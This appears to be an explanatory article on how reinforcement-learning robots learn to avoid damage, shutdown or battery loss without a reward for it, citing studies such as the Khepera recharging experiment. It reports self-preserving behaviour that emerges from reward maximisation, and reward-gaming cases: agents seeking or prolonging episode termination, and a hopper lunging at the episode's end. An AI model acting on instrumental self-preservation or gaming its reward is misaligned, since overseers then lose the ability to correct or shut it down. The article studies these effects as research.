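# Emergent self-protection in robots trained only on task reward

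## What does it mean for a robot to protect itself without a pain signal?

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score more. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, navigate buildings and handle objects. Often the score measures only how well the robot does its task, not the state of its body. A robot trained this way may still learn to avoid damage, because it stops scoring once it breaks down. Emergent self-protection is damage avoidance that arises this way, without a pain-like signal.

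For example, a small robot might deliver parcels along the corridors of an office building. The quickest way to several rooms passes close to the edge at the top of a staircase. The robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and nothing for anything else. These points are its *reward*, called a *task reward* because they measure only progress on the job. The robot's camera shows the staircase, but the robot has no damage sensor and its software contains no code specific to stairs. If the robot drives over the edge, it falls to the bottom, breaks an axle and stops earning points.

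The learning algorithm looks further than the next point. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose a working robot delivers one parcel per step and earns one point per parcel. Its return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99. A robot with a broken axle has a return of 0. A fall that breaks the axle therefore lowers the return by 10 or 100 points, depending on γ, even though nobody specified a penalty for falling. Whether that loss outweighs the time saved by the short route also depends on how often the short route ends in a fall.

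What the robot learns is a *policy*, a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Many algorithms arrive at a good policy by way of *value*, an estimate of the return that the robot can expect from a given situation. The patch of floor at the top of the stairs pays the same immediate reward as any other patch, but its value drops once the algorithm has data on what tends to follow. After each step the algorithm computes a correction,

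δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where V is the estimated value. Say γ is 0.9 and every patch of corridor starts at 10, the right figure for safe floor. The robot slips off the edge. It receives 0, and lying broken has a value of 0, so δ is −10. If the algorithm moves its estimate halfway, the edge patch falls to 5. On a later run the repaired robot rolls from the neighbouring patch onto the edge, delivers a parcel and stays upright. The correction for the neighbouring patch is now 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 10, or −4.5. That patch loses value although no accident happened there. If falls keep happening, the loss spreads back along the corridor in this way, and the policy comes to favour actions that lead elsewhere.

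The usual formalism treats the robot's wheels, motors and linkages as part of the environment, because the learner cannot change them at will. A broken axle is therefore a state of the environment, like a locked door, and it matters only because of the rewards the robot can no longer collect. Evolutionary methods do not use value estimates. They run many policies, keep the highest scorers, vary them slightly and repeat. A policy that drives off the stairs early collects a low total reward, so few later policies are derived from it. Evolution thus similarly selects against self-damage, but only through the score for the whole trial.

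Trainers usually divide practice into *episodes*, single attempts that each begin by resetting the robot to a starting point in working order. Because of the reset, a fall can only lose the robot points from the current episode. It loses most of them if it breaks early and almost none if it breaks just before the end.

### Sensing damage, losing points and feeling pain

Animals have a dedicated sensory channel for detecting harm. *Pain Terms* (2011), a glossary from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", which are stimuli that damage or threaten to damage normal tissue. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this process from pain, which it describes as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue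 damage. Its notes add that activity in sensory neurons does not by itself establish that anyone is in pain.

Nociception and pain can occur separately in patients. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* gives the example of a patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise in response to surgery, which is nociception without pain. After a stroke, a patient may suffer central neuropathic pain without nociception.

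Robots can have a counterpart of nociception. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, define it as "a descriptor of actual or potential physical damage in robots" and distinguish it from pain because pain is an emotional experience. A strain gauge in a leg would qualify, as would a reading that rises as a joint nears its mechanical stop. The learner can receive this information as a sensor input, a subtraction from the reward, or both. The term *damage signal* covers all of these.

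The experiment by Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues shows that a trainer can separate sensing potential damage from penalising it, though it doesn't show whether a robot feels anything. They simulated an arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint, and rewarded it for bringing its hand within 10 millimetres of a target. They treated the outer 10% at each end of a joint's range as potentially harmful. One version of the arm received only the reward, a second also lost points in the harmful zone, a third received readings from the zone as extra inputs but lost no points there, and a fourth had both the inputs and the deductions. The version with deductions alone had no dedicated damage sensor, but the joint angles it received were enough to locate the limits.

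The field's use of the word "pain" can be confusing. Junge, Qiu and Hughes, in *Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation*, call the output of a heat sensor on a gripper a "pain signal", in quotation marks. Raja and colleagues trace the word itself to the Latin *poena*, meaning punishment. The delivery robot has no damage sensor and no penalty for damage, only a return that drops when it breaks, so its design gives no reason to speak of pain.

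### Four routes from damage to learning

In *physical interruption*, damage or loss of power stops the robot from working, so it stops earning task reward. This happens when the robot falls down the stairs. Damage counts as harm only if it physically hinders the task. A cracked axle counts because the robot can no longer move parcels. If a scratched panel doesn't slow the robot down, its reward stays the same and it learns nothing from the scratch. The trainer doesn't have to define damage, but still controls the robot's surroundings, including how soon somebody repairs it.

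Many simulators do not model breakage, so trainers often use a rule called *designed termination* instead. It ends the episode, or cuts off future reward, when a chosen event such as a fall occurs, even if the robot might have been able to get up and continue. This works only if the algorithm counts the time after the ending as worth zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that an ending imposed by the clock needs different treatment. When time runs out on a robot that could have continued, the algorithm should still count the estimated value of the situation the robot was in. Software that treats a timeout like a fall will undervalue healthy situations merely because the clock stopped there. Treating a fall as a timeout would remove the automatic loss of future reward that deters the robot from falling.

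A *survival bonus* is a constant reward for every step in which the robot has not fallen or otherwise failed. It increases the return the robot loses by falling, by an amount the trainer chooses. A bonus of b points per step adds up to a discounted return of b/(1 − γ) if the robot stays up indefinitely, where γ is the discount factor. The robot also receives the bonus if it stays up but does no work.

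An *explicit damage penalty* subtracts points for measured harm. In a common teaching example, a robot collects empty cans, earns one point per can, and loses three points whenever its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. The rescue leaves the battery fully charged. Without the penalty, the robot would do best to search until its battery died, because being rescued and driving home to recharge each take one step in which it collects no cans. In this example, the physical interruption is too brief to discourage running flat, so the robot learns to avoid it only because of the penalty.

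Of these routes, only physical interruption doesn't require the trainer to define harm. The other three do, and the definition can be loose. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide to a widely used library of simulated training tasks, tells users to set the range of body heights that counts as "healthy" according to the robot's height. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot, its example range is 0.48 to 0.68 metres. A robot that crouched to 0.45 metres to pass under a table would count as unhealthy even if it were undamaged.

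The distinction matters for reading the experiments because robots said to have learned from "task reward" have often also been trained with designed termination or a survival bonus. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a standard simulated walker, combines both with an explicit penalty. Its stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over, so staying upright is already part of the task. By default, the walker receives 5 points for every step in which it is healthy, plus 1.25 points per step for each metre per second of forward speed. It would have to move at 4 metres per second for the speed reward to match the survival bonus. If it stood still for the full 1,000 steps of an episode, it would collect 5,000 points, less small deductions. The episode ends if the height of the torso leaves the range from 1 to 2 metres. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*,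 from a different simulator, contains a similar rule and applies it in the standard version of the task but not in the "hard" one.

Humanoid also deducts points for large contact forces, and the policy's 348 default inputs include the external forces on the body. These forces are a crude damage signal because they include ordinary footfalls. The Farama Foundation notes that a bug in version 4 of the software kept the contact penalty at zero, so two experiments that both report results on "Humanoid" may differ in whether the walker lost points for hard impacts.

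### When self-protection counts as emergent and instrumental

Self-protection is *instrumental* when a robot learns to avoid damage only because damage would reduce its task reward. We can reasonably call self-protection both emergent and instrumental if the reward function has no term for it, it develops through training, and it weakens when damage no longer reduces reward.

Checking the reward terms means reading the reward function line by line. A survival bonus fails the test because it directly rewards the robot for not having failed, and an explicit damage penalty fails because it directly punishes damage. Designed termination, in which the trainer ends the episode when the robot falls, technically passes. The robot avoids falling because it would lose task reward, so the avoidance is instrumental. But the trainer chose the event and made it cut off the reward, so a robot that learns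 to avoid it has shown less than one that learned which events to avoid from a real broken axle.

The requirement that protection appear through training excludes behaviour that engineers built in. The gripper of Junge and colleagues uses an analogue circuit to override its microcontroller and drop a hot object, about twice as fast as the microcontroller could. This reflex works from the first day and does not depend on reward. Avoiding danger through lack of skill should not count as caution either. For example, a delivery robot that has not yet learned to drive never goes near the stairs.

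The hardest condition to check, and the most decisive, is whether protection weakens when damage no longer reduces the robot's reward. Checking it requires a second training run in which the same damage has no effect on reward, for instance because the robot reappears at the top of the stairs, in working order, one step after falling. If the robot now cuts the corner, its earlier detour was instrumental. If it still takes the long way round, the detour had another cause, perhaps better grip on the carpet there. The comparison has to be between training runs, or at least allow for further training, because a finished policy can keep avoiding the stairs even after falling stops affecting reward.

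Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues measured potential damage in every version of their simulated arm, including one trained only on task reward, which neither sensed the damage nor lost points for it. They describe a reduction that came mostly in the first ten passes through the training set. For the reward-only arm, greater skill at the task is a more likely explanation than self-protection. The simulated joints did not wear out or seize up at their limits, so sparing them could not preserve future reward. The damage measure also adds up over time steps, and an arm that reaches its target sooner has fewer steps in which to strain a joint.

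The test concerns harm to the robot's own body, but experiments do not always measure that alone. A delivery robot can dent a wall or crush the parcel it is carrying. If a crushed parcel earns no point, the robot will learn to handle parcels gently, but that is task performance rather than self-protection. Protecting the parcel can even conflict with self-protection, as when the robot could save itself from a fall by letting the parcel go. In the set-up of Junge and colleagues, the heat sensor is on the gripper's finger, and the harm is to the gripper itself. Collision counts and contact forces are harder to interpret, because a collision exerts equal force on the robot and the object it hits. A robot that learns to hit things less often may be protecting its own shell, protecting the furniture, or just saving the time it takes to back up and try again.

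## When does task reward alone make avoiding damage the best policy?

When a trainer rewards only the task, damage matters only because the robot loses reward by breaking down. Avoiding damage is then the best policy if the robot stands to lose more reward from a risk than it gains by taking it.

### The penalty hidden in a breakdown

Suppose an action earns r points and leads to a situation with a value of V. With probability p the action also breaks the robot, which then earns nothing more. The expected return is

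r + (1 − p)γV = r + γV − pγV.

Without the risk of breaking, the return would be r + γV. The risk lowers it by pγV, as if the trainer deducted γV points each time the robot broke. Ending an episode by design has the same effect as a broken axle. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to copy example movements, a character that falls receives zero reward for the rest of the episode, partly to discourage falling.

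The reward a robot loses by breaking depends on how much it could still have earned. A robot that earns one point per step and has T steps left would lose (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) discounted points. With γ = 0.99, that is 63 points when 100 steps remain, 9.6 points when ten remain and 1 point when one remains. A skilled robot also has more to lose than a clumsy one. Early in training, a robot that cannot yet deliver anything has an expected return near zero, so it has almost no incentive to avoid damage until it learns its job.

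### Two routes past the stairs

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a room by a safe route of 12 steps or by a short route of 10 steps that passes the stairs. On the short route it breaks with probability p before it delivers. A delivery earns 1 point, and afterwards the robot faces the same choice with the next parcel. Let W be the value, at the moment of delivery, of that parcel plus everything the robot earns later. A reward on the tenth step carries a factor of γ⁹ and a reward on the twelfth a factor of γ¹¹, so the returns are

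safe route: γ¹¹W

short route: (1 − p)γ⁹W.

The short route is better when 1 − p > γ², or equivalently when p < 1 − γ². With γ = 0.99, the threshold for p is 1.99%.

The threshold does not depend on W, so it is the same for one parcel as for endless work. The short route brings the parcel and all later work two steps closer but also puts them at risk, so a larger W increases the gain and the loss in equal proportion. The calculation also omits the cost of repairs. At a 1.5% risk of breaking, the robot would take the short route and break about once in 67 trips, whether a new axle cost the owner 50 dollars or 5,000.

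The result changes if the robot breaks just after it delivers, perhaps because the stairs lie beyond the door. The parcel is then safe and only the later work is at risk, so a break costs W − 1 instead of W. The short route is better whenever

p < (1 − γ²) × W/(W − 1).

If the robot delivers parcels forever by the safe route, W is 1/(1 − γ¹²), or 8.8 points, and the threshold rises slightly to 2.2%. If only two parcels remain, the threshold for the first is 4.2%. With a single delivery, W is 1 and the robot has no later reward to lose, so it accepts any risk, even if it is sure to break.

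| Discount factor per step | Highest accepted risk, break before delivery | Highest accepted risk, break just after delivery, endless work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 1.99% | 2.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.20% | 0.20% |

The discount factor therefore changes the accepted risk almost a hundredfold. In this example, it is also the robot's only reason to hurry. A robot on a fixed shift would have another reason, since saving time on one trip leaves time for more parcels.

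### Risk near the end of an episode

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* includes a small test of how an agent handles risk as time runs out. A vehicle sits behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit, and earns 1 point only if it gets there in time. Staying in the queue gives it a 50% chance of moving forward. Overtaking gives it an 80% chance of moving forward but a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode.

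With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking is best because it succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting. With two steps left, waiting first is better. If the vehicle waits and then overtakes only if the queue has not moved, its probability of getting out is 50% + 50% × 80%, or 90%. If it overtakes at once and tries again when it neither advances nor crashes, the probability is 80% + 10% × 80%, or 88%.

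An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust its risk to the time left and its distance from the exit. Agents without that input settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, which differed between training runs. So a robot can become reckless near the end of an episode only if it can sense or infer that the end is approaching. The same work reports a simulated one-legged hopper that learned to throw itself forward in the last moments of an episode to gain distance, though it would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

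In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal in simulation to reach a target within six seconds. They gave the task reward only during the last second, based on how close the robot was to the target. They warn that if this window is too short, the policy learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation the reset follows immediately and the crash has no consequences, but a real robot would hit the ground. A window long enough to force the robot to stop in a stable posture solved the problem. The robot's caution at the target thus came from the length of the reward window, although Rudin and colleagues also penalised collisions, high torques and abrupt movements throughout.

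### How large a penalty guarantees avoidance

When lost return is too weak a deterrent, a trainer can add an explicit penalty for damage. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large this penalty must be. They note that damage can become unavoidable before it happens. Once a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop, for example, no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state *irrecoverable*, and they call an action unsafe if it leads to damage or to an irrecoverable state.

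Their result assumes that an engineer has specified which states count as damage, that each action has a single, fixed outcome, and that every reward lies between a minimum r_min and a maximum r_max. It also assumes that once an action makes damage unavoidable, the damage occurs within H steps. For the car, H is roughly the time it takes to brake to a stop.

Thomas and colleagues then change the task so that a damaged robot stays damaged for ever and loses C points on every step. They prove that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if

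C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The proof compares two extremes. At best, a robot that takes an unsafe action earns the maximum reward for H steps and then pays C for ever, for a return of

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

At worst, a robot that stays safe earns the minimum reward forever, which gives a return of r_min/(1 − γ). If that exceeds the highest return possible after an unsafe action, the best policy never takes one. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound on C. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed 0.106 points per step, or 10.6 points in total after discounting. This bound is usually larger than necessary because it compares two extreme cases, whereas the Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that guarantees safety in a given environment.

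The same inequality also shows when no penalty is needed, a case that Thomas and colleagues do not work out. If C is 0, a damaged robot earns nothing and pays nothing, which is plain termination. Setting C = 0 and rearranging gives

r_min > r_max(1 − γ^H).

Termination alone is therefore enough if even the worst reward available to a safe robot exceeds a certain share of the best reward available to any robot. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, that share is 9.6%. It rises to 65% for γ = 0.9 and falls to 1% for γ = 0.999. A longer delay before damage also raises it, because the doomed robot has more time to collect rewards. (In stating their assumption, Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state rather than from the action that led there. Counted that way, the robot can collect one more reward, and the share is 10.5%.)

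The delivery robot fails this condition because it earns 0 on most steps, but the condition is sufficient for avoiding damage, not necessary. The proof allows for a doomed robot that earns a point on each of its last ten steps, or 9.6 points in all, which is more than the 7.9 points a working robot can expect at the start of a safe trip. No real delivery robot could hand over a parcel on every step. It could deliver at most one before an inevitable break, so it would still do better to stay on the safe route than to drive off the stairs.

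A survival bonus can satisfy the condition by raising the minimum reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a bonus of 0.106 points per step is enough. The penalty is the same size because adding points for each intact step creates the same gap between intact and broken steps as subtracting them for each broken one.

The guarantee is weaker when outcomes depend on chance. In the delivery example, a larger penalty for breaking lowers the risk the robot accepts, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension that treats an action as unsafe if the probability of eventual damage reaches a chosen level, but they leave experiments with it to later work.

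Thomas and colleagues tested the fixed-outcome version on four simulated robots. Three had to avoid falling, and one had to keep its head off the ground. They removed the usual survival bonuses so that the task reward would not encode safety, and ended the episode at each violation. The version with C = 0 learned about as quickly as the version with the calculated penalty but committed more violations. These robots earn nothing for standing still and lose points for moving backwards, so the C = 0 condition does not hold and the theory does not guarantee avoidance. The comparison counts violations throughout training, including while the robots were still learning, so it is weaker evidence about finished policies. When they raised C further, violations fell and the robots learned their tasks more slowly.

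### Why the sign of the reward matters

So far, stopping has lowered the robot's return because its future rewards were positive. If all future rewards are negative, ending the episode early raises the return. Suppose a trainer who wants quick deliveries deducts one point per step and ends the episode when the robot delivers or breaks. With γ = 0.99, the safe route of 12 steps has a return of −11.4. If the edge of the stairs is three steps away, driving off it has a return of −3.0, so the best policy is to drive off the stairs. The trainer would have to add a reward of more than 9.4 points for the delivery to make the safe route better.

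Falling is attractive only because the deductions stop when the episode ends. If the robot kept losing a point per step while it lay broken, it would lose about 100 points in total. Physical interruption and designed termination can therefore have opposite effects when rewards are negative, even though they have the same effect when rewards are positive.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but no real computer could run. They define death as the point after which the agent no longer observes or acts, and show that an agent maximising its return treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. If the agent knows its environment and all rewards are between 0 and 1, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate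 death. If the trainer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, it seeks death when it can. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it changes the policy because the reward after death stays at 0.

The same problem can arise in practical training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines a simple controller that balances a pendulum upright and receives negative reward for tilt and effort. When the software ended attempts in which the pendulum tilted too far, a new local optimum appeared: the controller drove the pendulum past the limit to stop the negative reward. Training would not always reach this optimum, because a local optimum attracts only policies that start near it. Adding a survival bonus removed it, and so did converting the negative rewards into rewards that are never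 negative. The paper recommends the conversion as a default because it leaves no bonus or penalty to tune.

Discounting can distort behaviour even when the robot cannot end the episode early. Rudin and colleagues found that their robot tended to wait and then sprint to the target at the last moment, because later penalties for walking counted for less. To prevent this, the researchers had to add a penalty for standing still far from the target.

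### Survival bias and termination bias

Imitation learning offers a cleaner test because researchers there have varied the sign of the reward while keeping the task the same. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the robot receives no task reward and learns from an expert's demonstrations. A network called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that a given action came from the expert, and the robot's reward increases with D. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

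In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the usual software assigns a reward of 0 after an episode ends. The positive formula therefore acts as a survival bonus and the negative one as a penalty for each step, whatever the discriminator has learned. They illustrate the problem with an expert who walks from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A learner can copy the first move, step back, copy it again and only then go to the goal. Even if the step back gives no reward, the loop returns about 1.06 points with the positive formula and γ = 0.99, compared with 0.77 for the expert's direct path. The loop delays the final reward by two steps, which reduces it by 1.99%, as on the delivery robot's longer route, but the learner collects the reward for the first move twice.

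In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call the tendency to prolong an episode *survival bias* and the tendency to cut it short *termination bias*. They calculated that, with a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and nothing for others, a learner can collect more reward by looping forever once the discount factor γ reaches 0.618. Trainers almost always set γ higher than this.

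They then trained learners in five small grid worlds, including an empty room with a goal and a room where touching lava ends the episode, as reaching the goal does. The learners' success rates, over three training runs with 20 trials each, were as follows.

| Reward on each step | Empty room | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 85% |
| Fixed negative amount, no demonstrations | 100% | 65% |
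| Positive or negative, depending on D | 100% | 97% |

With positive rewards, episodes in every world ran until the time limit, so the learner in the lava room avoided both the lava and the goal. It would have scored perfectly on a safety test that counted only deaths. With a fixed negative reward, the learner had no information about the task but still reached the goal in the empty room every time, because reaching it was the only way to end the episode. Jena and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the lava room to termination bias. That is plausible, although the success rate doesn't show whether a learner that failed touched the lava or ran out of time.

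*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem to two tests, each with three states. The learner can move back and forth between the first two states until ten steps have passed, or step from the second into the third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every state earns +1, so the best policy is to avoid the third state. In EarlyTerm−, every state earns −1, so the best policy is to enter the third state as soon as possible. The learners saw demonstrations of the best policy but not these rewards.

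Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL on both tests. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random choice on EarlyTerm−. The third showed the opposite pattern. Whether the learner prolonged or ended its episode therefore depended on details of the code.

These learners had no bodies to damage, and their rewards came from a discriminator instead of a task. But ending an episode still cut off all later rewards, as it does for a robot, and this offers a rival explanation for apparent self-protection. A simulated walker that stays upright under an always-positive reward may have learned only to prolong its episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues similarly note that a learner can often solve imitation tasks as long as the reward is positive. The bias can also change during training. When rewards could be positive or negative, they found that rewards tend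 to be negative at first, while the discriminator easily recognises the unskilled learner, and that learners then often end their episodes early.

### Finding out that damage is costly

These calculations assume that the robot already has accurate estimates of the risks. In practice it has to learn them, usually by breaking. Thomas and colleagues note that a *model-free* method, which learns values directly from experience without predicting what its actions will do, typically has to commit some violations before it can learn to avoid them. If the short route breaks the delivery robot on 2% of trips, the robot has a 36% chance of completing 50 trips intact. Farsighted robots need even more data, because rarer accidents affect which policy is best for them. With γ = 0.999, the best policy avoids a 0.5% risk of breaking, but a robot taking that risk on every trip has a 61% chance of completing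 100 trips without an accident.

Survival can make a learner less cautious. Martin and colleagues prove that each time AIXI survives a real risk of death, it shifts its belief from the true, dangerous environment towards an otherwise identical safe one. For example, suppose a robot initially thinks a route is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 2% risk of destroying it on each trip. After surviving 50 trips, it should put the probability of danger at 27%. Only dying could correct AIXI's mistake, and it cannot learn after it dies. A robot in training can learn from such an accident because someone repairs it or resets the simulation, and the learning algorithm keeps the record. However, the algorithm cannot record damage that the simulator does not model.

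A robot can avoid some of these accidents by predicting them. The method of Thomas and colleagues learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate what will happen next. Errors accumulate as each prediction feeds into the next, so the simulations run only ten steps ahead. This works for falls, which follow quickly from a mistake, but not for slow wear. Suppose a hard bump starts a crack that breaks the axle 500 steps later. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 points when the axle breaks counts for only 0.66 points at the time of the bump. Even a robot that predicted the break perfectly would accept the bump to deliver one parcel immediately.

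The learning algorithm also has to trace the loss back to the action that caused it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Rudin and colleagues ran into it because their robot earned its task reward only at the end of the episode, and only if it had not crashed. This outcome was hard to predict for the network that estimated values, and changing only the random seed could make a training run fail. They made training more stable by collecting twice as many consecutive steps from each simulated robot before every update and by shortening the episodes from 20 seconds to six.

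## Has a physical robot learned to keep itself running without being rewarded for it?

A small wheeled robot learned to recharge itself without being rewarded for it in the 1990s, though its battery was simulated. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) evolved a neural network on the robot itself and scored it only for moving fast and staying away from walls. The best network drove the robot back to a charging corner when its charge ran low, although it received no score while the robot was there.

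### The design of the experiment

The robot, a Khepera, is 55 mm wide, weighs 70 grams and has eight infrared sensors that detect objects up to 4 or 5 cm away. Floreano and Mondada put it in a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm in a dark room. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner, and black paint covered the floor under and around it, out to about 8 cm. When the robot drove onto the paint, its simulated battery instantly recharged to full.

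The network had 12 inputs: the eight infrared sensors, two light sensors, a floor-brightness sensor and a reading of the battery's charge. These inputs fed five hidden units, which also received the previous activity of all five and set the speeds of the two wheels. The network's 102 connection weights and thresholds stayed fixed while the robot ran and changed only between generations. Each generation consisted of 100 networks, which the software tried in turn on the same robot, and a new network could combine segments of two earlier ones.

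The score at each step, known in this field as the *fitness*, was

Φ = V(1 − i),

where V is the average rotation speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, both between 0 and 1. A robot at full speed in the open scores close to 1, and one right against a wall scores close to 0. The software added up the scores from every step, except those on the black paint, and divided the total by 150.

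A full battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps. A robot that never recharged could therefore collect at most a third of the theoretical maximum. Floreano and Keller (2010) note in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that a robot had to recharge at least twice to last all 150 steps. The software did not discount points earned later in a trial.

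A robot could also score reasonably well without recharging, by spinning in the middle of the arena until its battery ran out, because V measures how fast the wheels turn, not how far the robot travels. This was a realistic possibility, given an earlier experiment that Mondada and Floreano report in *Evolution of neural control structures*. They used the same formula in a maze without a battery or a charger, and the robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the widest open space. They added a penalty for turning to stop the circling, then removed it for the battery experiment.

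Parking on the charger would have kept the robot running for all 150 steps but earned it almost no reward. Extra running time increased the reward only if the robot spent it moving in the open.

### What the best robot did

The experiment ran for 240 generations over ten days. The researchers entered the room only to replace blown bulbs. According to Mondada and Floreano, the best robots reached the limit of 150 steps after about 150 generations. In the last 90 generations, the best robots tended to spend less time on the charger.

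Floreano and Mondada then tested the best network of the final generation in detail. It drove the robot off the charger, crossed the arena at nearly full speed and came back with about 10% of its charge left, enough for five more steps. Floreano's later paper, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, gives the remaining charge as about 2%, enough for one step. The margin was thin in both accounts because of the scoring. Each visit filled the battery completely but took a few steps in which the robot earned no points, so returning early wasted time, though the trial ended if the robot returned even one step too late.

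A robot that roams a small arena will sometimes cross the charger by accident. To check whether the charge level mattered, Floreano and Mondada started the robot from four places at equal distances from the charger, once with a full battery and once with 12% charge. It avoided the charging corner when the battery was full and drove straight there when the charge was low. A general attraction to the light near the charger cannot explain this, because the light was the same both times.

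Floreano and Mondada also recorded the activity of the five hidden units. One unit's activity stayed low and constant while the robot roamed, apart from brief changes after turns. When the battery became low, it rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. The unit's activity also varied with the robot's position and heading, and they compare this to cells in the rat hippocampus that fire in particular places. The recordings show that the unit's activity tracked the low battery, but not that the unit caused the return. When the researchers cut all the recurrent connections, the robot could no longer navigate properly, so that test could not isolate the unit's role.

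In another test, Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps. The robot still crossed the arena and turned at the walls, though along more curved paths. For the last 18 steps before its battery ran out, it circled in the middle of the arena, probably in search of the light. It began circling with about a third of a full charge left, the same level at which they think it normally began its return.

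### Where the method failed

The robot missed the charger from a few starting positions, usually by a few millimetres and at most by 3 cm. It could reach the charger from the same positions if it passed through them while already moving, because its hidden units' activity depended partly on what had happened before.

The robot also depended on the lamps being near the charger. When Floreano moved the lamps to another corner and left the charger where it was, the robot drove to the lamps and stayed near them until its battery ran out. When he left the lamps in place but disabled the charger, the robot kept driving around on the black paint until its battery died. The network had therefore evolved a response to low charge that worked in one layout, but it had no way to look elsewhere when that response failed.

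Further evolution corrected the error, although no single robot learned from running out of power. Floreano restarted the procedure from the final population with the lamps in each of the other three corners. Performance returned to its original level within 20 generations, compared with 240 generations, or about 250 hours, for the first run. The recovery was fast partly because the population was still varied, and some networks that had been mediocre in the old layout did better in the new one.

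Obstacles were a more serious problem. When Floreano and Mondada placed small round obstacles in the arena from the start, the robot did not learn to reach the charger regularly. They then added the obstacles only after homing had evolved, but even after almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions.

A repeat of the original experiment with different initial weights succeeded in only 150 generations, so the result was not a single lucky run. But the detailed tests all concern the best network from the first run, so they do not show whether other successful networks used their battery reading in the same way.

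### Similar scores from different strategies

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Anil Seth of the University of Sussex found that a robot can keep itself charged while largely ignoring its battery. He repeated the experiment in simulation with the same network layout and a very similar score. In one version he added a lot of random variation to the sensors, the robot's movements and the size of the arena, and in the other he added very little. Both versions produced robots that scored equally high and repeatedly returned to the charger.

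Seth then removed either the light or the charger. The robots from the noisy simulations changed their behaviour much as the original Khepera had, circling when the light was missing and searching the corner when the charger was missing. The robots from the low-noise simulations kept to much the same paths as before. They drove in straight lines and turned at the walls, a route that happened to cross the charger often enough in a predictable arena. Their hidden units responded mostly to the infrared sensors, and far fewer responded to the battery reading than in the other group.

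A long running time is therefore weak evidence that a robot responds to a threat. The low-noise robots passed the same survival test as the others, but their route did not depend on whether they needed power. The original Khepera provides stronger evidence because it took different paths with full and low batteries and evolved on hardware, where noise is unavoidable. When Seth loaded his networks onto a real Khepera, only those from the noisy simulations worked without adjustment.

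In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) found a similar mixture of strategies in a harder version of the task. Their simulated Khepera needed 100 steps on the charger for a full recharge and could not sense the floor's colour. They moved the charger to a random place for each attempt and ran evolution ten times for each of four network designs. In the most successful design, the network chose between behaviours that had evolved separately, such as avoiding obstacles and stopping. These robots explored until their energy was dangerously low, drove to the light and stayed until they were fully charged.

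Most of the robots whose networks controlled their movements directly stayed close to the charger and entered it at random. One such design still averaged 6,044 points, only 6% less than the most successful design's 6,442. When Godzik and colleagues halved the charging speed, the robots that waited for a full battery adapted by waiting longer, but every robot of the 6,044-point design failed to keep going.

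Their results also suggest that homing can evolve despite obstacles. Robots that evolved in an empty arena could not reach the charger when an obstacle stood in the way, but robots that evolved with obstacles from the start did about as well as before. The comparison with the physical experiment is loose, since a robot that stays near the charger seldom has to get around obstacles.

### How far recharging counts as self-protection

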